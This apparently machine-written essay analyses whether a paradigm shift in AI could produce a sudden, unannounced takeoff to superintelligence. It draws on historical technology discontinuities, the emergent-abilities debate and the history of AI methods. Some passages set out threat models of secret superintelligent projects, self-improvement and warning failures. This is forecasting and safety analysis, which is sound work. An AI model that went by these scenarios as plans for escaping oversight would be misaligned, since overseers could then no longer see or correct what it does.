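# Paradigm shifts in AI and the possibility of a sudden takeoff without public warning

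## What counts as a paradigm shift, and what a takeoff without warning would require

AI researchers often call a change in their main way of building systems a paradigm shift. The field has had several since it got its name in the 1950s. Researchers began with handwritten rules, moved on to statistics, then to large neural networks, and now work mostly with language models, which learn by predicting text.

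Some researchers think a future shift could be very abrupt. In this scenario, a small group changes how an AI system learns. At first, existing products do everything the new system can do, and do it better, and hardly anyone notices it. A year or two later, or possibly within weeks, it is superhuman in nearly every field, and nobody outside the project knew this was coming. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects something close to this, but acknowledges that most colleagues in AI safety think it wildly improbable or already disproved.

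### How researchers use the word "paradigm"

The word "paradigm" owes its present use to the 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything scientists in a field share during normal work, including their theories, instruments and values. In the narrow sense, it is a single piece of work so successful that others model their own work on it, as physicists did with Newton's *Principia*. Most of the time, scientists solve puzzles with the tools their paradigm gives them, and they ignore or explain away results that do not fit. If enough of these results pile up, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm then takes over.

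*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) fits the history of AI into this scheme, but with practical bottlenecks rather than Kuhn's awkward results prompting the shifts. For instance, writing down expert knowledge rule by rule proved too slow, so researchers turned to programs that found rules in data.

Most AI researchers use the term more loosely. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers who work on language processing, many of whom applied "paradigm shift" to changes of method that come along every few years. They disagreed on what qualifies. Several counted prompting (getting a model to do a task by wording the request well), but most saw the current work on it as a distraction from anything fundamental. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) goes further and counts shifts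 task by task, so a new way of extracting events from text is a shift for that task alone. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) puts "paradigm changes" in quotation marks and uses it for the year's mild surprises.

On Kuhn's account, a revolution follows a crisis, which serves as a warning that is hard to miss because people in the field have lost faith in their tools. The looser sense requires no crisis, since a new method can replace one that was working well just by working better. A middle meaning is the most useful for judging how abrupt such changes are: a paradigm is the method most of a research field builds on at a given time, and a paradigm shift is the replacement of one such method by another.

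### Three levels of change

Nearly all leading AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a calculation in which numbers representing the pixels of an image or the words of a text pass through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large network has billions of weights.

Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss function measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over a vast number of examples turns random weights into useful ones.

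Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, and researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many.

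A paradigm can change at three levels. The deepest is the whole approach, which determines whether a system's knowledge comes from experts who write it down or from patterns a program finds in data. The next is the architecture, which is how a network's units connect and pass information. The shallowest is the training method, which covers what the network is trained on and what counts as success.

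The table lists the main shifts. The dates up to the 1990s come from Dhar, except for the starting date. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to a 1955 proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College the next year. The dates for the 2020 and 2022 training stages come from Karpathy. Willison's review of the year (2025) dates reasoning models to OpenAI's release of o1.

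| Date | What changed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop launches the field; early programs search through possible moves in games | Starting point |
| Late 1960s to late 1980s | Expert systems apply if-then rules that specialists supply | Whole approach |
| Late 1980s and 1990s | Machine learning finds rules and statistical patterns in data | Whole approach |
| About 2012 | Deep learning: networks with many layers take in raw images, sound and text | Whole approach |
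| 2017 | The transformer appears, and goes on to replace the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time | Architecture |
| About 2020 | Pretraining: one large model learns from general text before anyone gives it a particular task | Training method |
| About 2022 | Further training on human examples and ratings turns text predictors into assistants | Training method |
| September 2024 | Reasoning models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers | Training method |
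| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Unsettled |

Some of these labels are debatable. Dhar treats pretrained models as a new paradigm on a par with deep learning, whereas Karpathy treats pretraining as the first step in a recipe that developers have kept extending. GPT-6 Astra is harder to place. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported from the launch that OpenAI presented the model as the likely beginning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users intend), all of which existed before the model.

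Since 2017, the changes that can be classified have all been to architecture or training, and newer training stages have added to the older ones rather than replacing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A new training stage can build on a model that expensive earlier training has already made very capable, while a new whole approach may have to start from nothing. A jump from unimpressive to superhuman therefore fits a change of the whole approach best. A new training method could also produce a large jump, but from a starting point that outsiders already find impressive.

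### Takeoff in the laboratory and in the world

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares two ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth, and defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

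The two measures can diverge because a laboratory can make rapid progress before the economy changes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is used in widely available products and when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. If progress is fast inside the laboratory but spreads slowly, outsiders may learn little until the company decides to release something, and economic statistics would not help them. A forecast that AI will change the economy only gradually is therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff inside one company.

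A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend on some measure, and its size is the number of years of past progress it equals. If a score that had been rising two points a year jumped twenty points overnight, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Paradigm shifts and discontinuities can happen separately. Researchers can move to a new method over several years while scores stay on trend, and a company can jump above the trend with an old method by suddenly spending far more on compute.

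The worry about a sudden takeoff is much older than language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces related ideas from a remark by John von Neumann, reported in 1958, to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that competitive advantage would drive people to build superintelligent machines. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the matter at length on a blog. Yudkowsky thought a single project could rapidly outpace the rest of the world, which became known as "foom", while Hanson expected many smaller advances spread over many competing groups. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014.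 It also offered a rough formula in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Good's machines would speed up this growth by adding to the effort, but a much better method could also speed it up by reducing the difficulty. A sudden takeoff after a paradigm shift therefore does not depend on AI improving itself, though self-improvement could shorten the takeoff further.

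### The conditions for a takeoff without warning

The hypothesis needs all of the following to be true:

1. A method much better than today's exists, and somebody finds it.
2. The first version that does anything useful is already close to superintelligence.
3. Building that version takes little compute.
4. Outsiders get no warning they can use.

These conditions can hold or fail separately. Suppose a far better method exists, but the first useful system built with it is only about as capable as an average office worker. Companies would then probably sell such systems, and newspapers would write about them, for months or years. The later stages might still go quickly, but the public would have had warning. Or suppose the first useful version is close to superintelligence but takes an enormous new data centre to train. Only a few companies or governments could build it, and their orders for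 chips and electricity would be hard to hide. Even a cheap and powerful method might give plenty of warning if its inventors published early and other researchers understood the work.

A method that needs "little compute" might run on a few ordinary graphics cards, which would put superintelligence within reach of thousands of groups, most of them unknown to any government. It might instead need a large data centre, but no larger than the ones leading companies already own, which would keep it out of reach for nearly everyone. In either case, new chip purchases would give no warning, but governments would have far more groups to watch in the first.

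A takeoff without warning could also happen without a paradigm shift. A company might push current methods much further, use the resulting system only for its own research, and keep quiet about it. Evidence about secrecy is therefore relevant to the fourth condition, but not to whether a better method exists.

Because the conditions affect one another, an estimate for the whole chain depends on how likely each condition is given the earlier ones. If the new method is cheap, for example, one of the main sources of warning disappears. If each of the four conditions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 6%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. Moderate disagreements about individual conditions can therefore produce very large disagreements about the scenario.

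### How warning can fail

A warning has to be early and specific enough for somebody to act on it. There are three ways outsiders could end up without one.

The project may produce no signal. A small team working on hardware it already owns has no need to raise money or sell a product. If a single training run takes its system from poor results to superhuman ones, even the team may have no evidence beforehand that it is about to succeed. Inspections and disclosure rules would not help, because there would be nothing to find until the run was under way, and only preparations already made would be useful.

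A signal may exist but stay hidden inside the organisation. A company's staff see its unpublished methods, its test results and the work its systems do internally. Sarma and colleagues point out that the laboratories hold the best data on how far AI already speeds up AI research, such as productivity figures and records of code changes. Reporting duties, outside inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary leaks could all help outsiders learn of such a signal.

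Or the signal may be public without anyone recognising it. The crucial idea might be in a paper with modest results on a toy problem, among thousands of similar papers. Byrnes thinks the path to a new paradigm runs through work of this kind. Attention also tends to go to the dominant method. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that anyone who tries to break with the paradigm gets bad reviews, and that bad reviews are now fatal. That was one person's complaint, and far more interviewees blamed the growth of the field and inexperienced reviewers than built-in hostility to new ideas. But either problem could leave a good idea unread. More disclosure would do little to help, since the information is already available. Outsiders would need a better way to tell which small results will grow into large ones.

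A single project could fail to give warning in more than one of these ways. Its founding idea might appear in a paper that hardly anyone reads, and the first large system built on it might then stay inside a company. The people best placed to recognise the paper's importance would then have a commercial reason not to mention it.

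## How a jump is measured, and how often technologies jump

A takeoff without warning would require a very large jump in ability, so it helps to know how often technologies jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for past jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers technologies from pyramids to superconductors, along with two measures of progress in AI.

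### Counting a jump in years

The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes in full, has four main steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its record values over time.
2. Decide what trend the records were following before the advance, and work out its yearly rate. The trend is usually linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year).
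3. Divide the size of the advance by the yearly rate. The result is the number of years the advance would have taken at the old pace.
4. Subtract the years that really passed since the previous record.

An invented example shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose the heaviest load a cargo drone could carry was 40 kg in 2000 and 80 kg in 2010, and in 2015 a new design lifts 640 kg. If the trend was linear, the load grew by 4 kg a year, and the advance of 560 kg equals 140 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 135 years. If the trend was exponential, the load doubled every ten years. Going from 80 kg to 640 kg takes three doublings, or 30 years, which leaves a discontinuity of 25 years.

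AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large, so the same drone could fall into either class. The researchers choose the trend by judgement and lean towards exponential when the data are ambiguous. They call a discontinuity robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. The drone's discontinuity would probably not count as robust, because there were only two earlier records.

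### What the survey found

The survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's summary gives 37 in one place). Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less clear ones. The ten are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one of these large jumps. The jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of each trend, but accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data.

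For nuclear weapons, the measure is how many kilograms of TNT would match the power of one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years, and then reached about 4,500 in 1945. At the old pace, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken more than 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and still more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

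Atomic bombs may not have brought a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares cost per death instead, and finds that atomic bombs were about as expensive as firebombing during the war, even including the whole Manhattan Project, and about ten times cheaper by 1950. But a government that had planned around the price of explosives would have been unprepared for a single aircraft that could destroy a city.

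The transatlantic flight of 1919 was about four times faster than the fastest liner, a jump of about 350 years of progress. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of around 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The same thing happened with intercontinental missiles in 1957, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace thinks that anyone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted that jump.

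Other jumps happened because people wanted one extreme quality and accepted the drawbacks. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The German gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous known record of about one mile, but its main purpose was to frighten Parisians. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed discoveries in basic physics.

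Discontinuities were also much more common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but are not the main point of the product. The 16 trends that tracked features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a jump of a century or more. This is probably because, as AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests, people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and there are plenty of small ones to find. General problem-solving ability is closer to a main job than to a feature, which counts somewhat against a jump in AI, although six trends is a small sample.

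Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition contest, where only two years of data preceded the famous 2012 result.

### Correcting for the way the cases were chosen

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, gathering around ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty, and pursuing those that looked promising and had usable data. The 32% figure therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary technology jumps, and the researchers treat it as a loose upper bound. The need for data also lowered the count of jumps. The price of books, for instance, fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, but the earlier price record is too unclear for the fall to count as robust.

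The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had no particular interest in jumps. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%), including the Wright brothers' aircraft, had a "big" jump.

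This avoids one bias but relies more on one person's impressions. Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for large, robust jumps, which would make four technologies in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the same technologies, which allows a partial check on that guess. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of the eight.

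For AI itself, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30%, but admitted that the adjustment was not principled.

### Whether AI is a special case

AI Impacts sees no good reason to put the chance of a jump in AI above the low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* goes through eleven arguments that a jump is more likely in AI, and the group is not convinced by any of them.

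The argument closest to the idea of a paradigm shift is that intelligence may depend on one simple method, so whoever found it would make most of the progress in a single step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. Raising the estimated chance of a jump would require evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. This is a fair demand, but someone could meet it, perhaps with evidence from the study of the brain.

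Another argument is that a new kind of machine can begin at a high level. There was no trend in roller coasters before the first one, and the first general AI might likewise arrive already very capable. But AI Impacts argues that if its abilities were important, they would also cause a jump in some broader measure with a long history, such as how well a company can turn resources into profit, and such measures seldom jump.

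Smooth technical progress can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold, such as when boats become just good enough to reach the next island. But if people can see that crossing the threshold would bring a large gain, they will spend more and more to cross it, until the cost has used up much of that gain. For example, if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times more to build one. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its value for money would hardly jump.

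Investment can rise gradually ahead of a valuable technology only if people recognise its potential early. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reports that physicists generally came to believe such weapons were plausible in about 1939, only six years before the first bombs, which left no time for decades of gradually rising investment. An AI method whose value nobody recognised could likewise attract little investment until shortly before it became extremely valuable.

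Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, also expects no great jump, but he argues from how research usually progresses. He calls the issue "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019) explains in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* as how far AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson considers a sudden takeoff from one small system unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy. In most fields, most of the value comes from many small innovations, so a team with one good idea gains only a modest lead.

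Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This 2017 program learned the board game Go without studying human games and outplayed its predecessors. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's view of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. In most research fields, citations are distributed among papers in nearly the same way once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of citations, and Hanson expected that they would not. Citations are reasonable evidence about the usual size of ideas but weaker evidence about the extremes, because the common distribution already allows for a few enormous successes and a sudden takeoff might need only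 one. Citation counts would also miss a method whose inventors never published it.

### Jumps that come from the measure

Sometimes the way researchers measure performance creates a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, any mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of solving the problem is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
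|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of complete solutions would barely rise while per-step accuracy went from 50% to 70%, and would then climb rapidly, even though the number of wrong steps fell steadily throughout.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results, and gives dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, models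 trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Even the largest GPT-3 could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and proposed trying a different design. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute, so the task had required more scale rather than a new paradigm.

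Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could partly explain the sharp improvements. On six of the tasks, they found that small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers even while their test scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because some sharp improvements also appeared on multiple-choice questions, where there is no chain of steps to get wrong.

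In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained most of the apparent jumps in what language models can do. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets an answer of *L* tokens completely right with a probability of about *p* to the power *L*. So *p* can rise smoothly as models grow while the share of perfect answers rises sharply.

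"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way models are scored. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers in GPT-3's arithmetic turned a sudden improvement into a gradual one. With many more test problems, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums at all did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image networks by scoring them without partial credit.

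Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions using graded scores, including the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance still improved only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence. Under that threshold, four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several graded measures of small models changed abruptly at the same point, which is hard to explain by harsh scoring.

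*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 does too. It says that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, but that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. Its example is the addition of large numbers, where a new way of using the models, prompting them to work step by step, sharply improved their performance.

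*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking an apparent jump by switching to a graded score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompts, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible improvement. Looking for these internal changes early enough could also give warning of a jump.

A jump that disappears under a graded score can still matter a great deal in practice. A company that needs a ten-step job done without mistakes has little use for a system that succeeds 3% of the time, but it may rely on one that succeeds 90% of the time. Similarly, aircraft range improved gradually, but a plane with slightly too little range could not cross the Atlantic. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore more reassuring about whether progress can be predicted than about whether its effects will be sudden.

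Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concluded from the same result that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. That holds only if somebody is tracking the right graded measure and knows which level of it matters. On the second condition, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extending a straight line for another year or two often works, but that the line's height does not show what the system will be able to do when it gets there.

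### Applying the base rate to a technology that might improve itself

At the survey's average rate of 0.1% a year, any one trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in a decade. This is a reasonable starting point for a single broad measure of AI ability, and a much higher estimate would need a reason specific to AI. It is much more likely that at least one of the many narrower AI measures will jump, but a jump in a single narrow skill would not amount to a takeoff.

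Counting in years also makes jumps look small in a fast-moving field. Nuclear weapons were a 7,000-year jump partly because explosives had improved so slowly before them. In AI, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. A secret project that used a hundred times as much compute as anyone else would be less than three years ahead of that trend, too little to qualify as even a moderate discontinuity in the survey. Yet a jump of a few years in AI could be more dangerous than a jump of a century in bridge building.

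AI Impacts acknowledges that an intelligence explosion driven by self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step might be only a little faster than the one before. In a pilot study cited by the International AI Safety Report, forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. That would triple the pace of progress, but AI Impacts' method would record a discontinuity of four years, well below its minimum of ten.

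In the survey, the pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace cautions that the link between jumps and changes of pace was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often a sign that more fast progress is coming.

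But people did the research behind all these trends. A better AI system might help design its successor, which a longer bridge could not do. Sempere acknowledges that the historical estimates may apply only while humans are doing the research. AI Impacts responds to the general worry about feedback loops by arguing that they are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate.

Its data include something like a feedback loop that stopped. British warships grew along a curve so steep that, if extended, it would have reached infinite size by the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before that date, and on many measures nobody built a bigger ship for some forty years.

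Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that when Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear technology, he means a nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add fuel. This is separate from the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons, and the survey did not count how often such processes run away and how often they stall. Whether self-improving AI would run away or stall depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next, and on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

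## From hand-written rules to statistics and deep learning

The AI Impacts survey included only two trends from AI, too few to judge how abruptly the field changes its methods. The years up to 2012 are a better test because researchers changed their whole approach several times. How fast performance rose once a new method arrived is a separate question from how fast researchers switched to it. A takeoff without warning depends mainly on a very fast rise in performance, but if researchers switch slowly and in public, outsiders have longer to notice that something is happening.

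### Perceptrons and expert systems

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights, in 1958. Each unit multiplied its inputs by their weights, added the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. According to *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021), the important novelty was a simple procedure for learning the weights from examples.

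In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued in *Perceptrons* that single-layer networks were too limited for serious use and that more complex ones would generally be impossible to train.

The usual illustration of the first point is a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, that should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*. The unit must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights avoids this. Adding a second layer of units does, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one.

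Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the team behind AlexNet, began graduate work on AI in Edinburgh in 1972. By then, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, the idea of building AI from neural networks was in disrepute. The networks worked as well as they had before 1969, but researchers had become convinced that neural networks could not get much better.

Minsky and Papert turned out to be wrong about training. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce it. By the mid-1990s banks were using a network designed by Yann LeCun to process cheques, and at one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by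 surprise*. But such networks did badly on larger, more complex images, and the field gave up on neural networks for a second time, with many researchers moving to statistical methods that were easier to analyse mathematically.

Expert systems failed for a more practical reason. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, traces their popularity in the 1980s to excitement about ambitious projects to write down common sense as rules. As the projects went on, researchers found that a system needed far too many rules to do anything useful, so costs rose and progress slowed.

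### How statistics replaced rules

Programs that learned from data avoided this problem. For example, an IBM group that included Fred Jelinek and Robert Mercer treated speech recognition as a problem in probability. In 1988 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM proposed doing the same for translation.

Suppose the program has to translate a French sentence *f*. It looks for the English sentence *e* that makes this product as large as possible:

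P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e* in English, so it is higher for fluent sentences. P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of getting *f* as the French version of *e*, so it is higher when *e* is faithful to *f*. By Bayes' rule, the sentence *e* with the largest product P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*) is the most probable translation of *f*.

Suppose a program is translating the French *j'ai faim* (the probabilities here are invented). "I have hunger" matches the French word for word, so P(*f* | *e*) might be 0.2, but English speakers rarely write it, so P(*e*) might be one in 100 million. "I am hungry" is a looser match, so its P(*f* | *e*) might be only 0.05, but its P(*e*) is a hundred times higher. The product of the two probabilities is therefore 25 times larger for "I am hungry", and the program chooses it without any rule about how the French express hunger.

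The program estimates both probabilities by counting, using a large amount of English text for P(*e*) and texts that exist in both languages for P(*f* | *e*). Speech recognition uses the same formula, with a sound recording in place of the French sentence. Such a system improves as people collect more text, whereas a rule-based one improves only as fast as experts can write rules.

Many machine translation researchers were moving to statistical methods before results clearly jumped. In *Statistical versus knowledge based machine translation*, Wilks, Church and colleagues (1996) looked at the field eight years after IBM proposed a statistical approach. Translation systems of various kinds were in daily use at the European Commission and at an American government office in Ohio, and vendors had sold more than 6,000 in Japan. But nobody had made the breakthrough needed for fully automatic translations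 of indisputably high quality.

### How long researchers took to switch

Three studies have measured these changes in the research literature. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (2008), Hall, Jurafsky and Manning started from Kuhn's observation that scientists who change paradigm also change vocabulary. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They set the model to find 100 topics in about 12,500 computational linguistics papers, then plotted each topic's prominence by year from 1978 to 2006.

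Probabilistic models began to rise in 1988. Hall and colleagues looked at the ten papers from that year that best fitted the new statistical topics. Six were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition, including the IBM group. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the field's two main conferences, so someone who followed only that meeting would have missed nearly all of them. Eight appeared at the other main conference or at a meeting on applications.

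Church and Liberman report that very few papers at ACL conferences were statistical in 1990, and nearly all were a decade later. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007) plots the same shift using two independent surveys of the meetings, one of them by Jelinek. Counting from 1988, when the first prominent statistical papers appeared, the approach took about twelve years to become almost completely dominant.

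*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) tracked researchers rather than words. It assigned topics to about 13,000 papers and recorded which pairs of topics shared authors in each year. Years with similar patterns fell into three stable periods, but between 1995 and 2001 no year closely resembled any other, because researchers kept changing what they worked on.

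Anderson and colleagues credit much of the switch to the United States government. From 1989 to 1994 it sponsored workshops and evaluations in which research groups tested their systems on the same task, such as answering spoken questions about flights. These brought in speech researchers, who already used statistics. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the records in 1989, 25 worked on speech recognition. Sixteen of those 25 stopped publishing at ACL conferences once the evaluations ended, but nine stayed. So the field changed partly because new people joined it.

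In a broader study of AI for MIT Technology Review, Hao counted words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, from 1993 to November 2018. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those that declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those that grew most. The count shows researchers moving away from rule-based systems by the early 2000s and neural networks becoming more popular from the early 2010s. As Hao acknowledges, the archive holds only a fraction of each year's work, and its first papers appeared decades after the field began.

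The shift to statistical methods took about a decade, slower than the computer scientist Pedro Domingos suggested when he told Hao that every so often "a switch flips" and everyone converges on one technique. His description better fits computer vision after 2012.

### What AlexNet was

ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest using part of it. Each team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and built a program to label new ones. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and the main score, the top-5 error, was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

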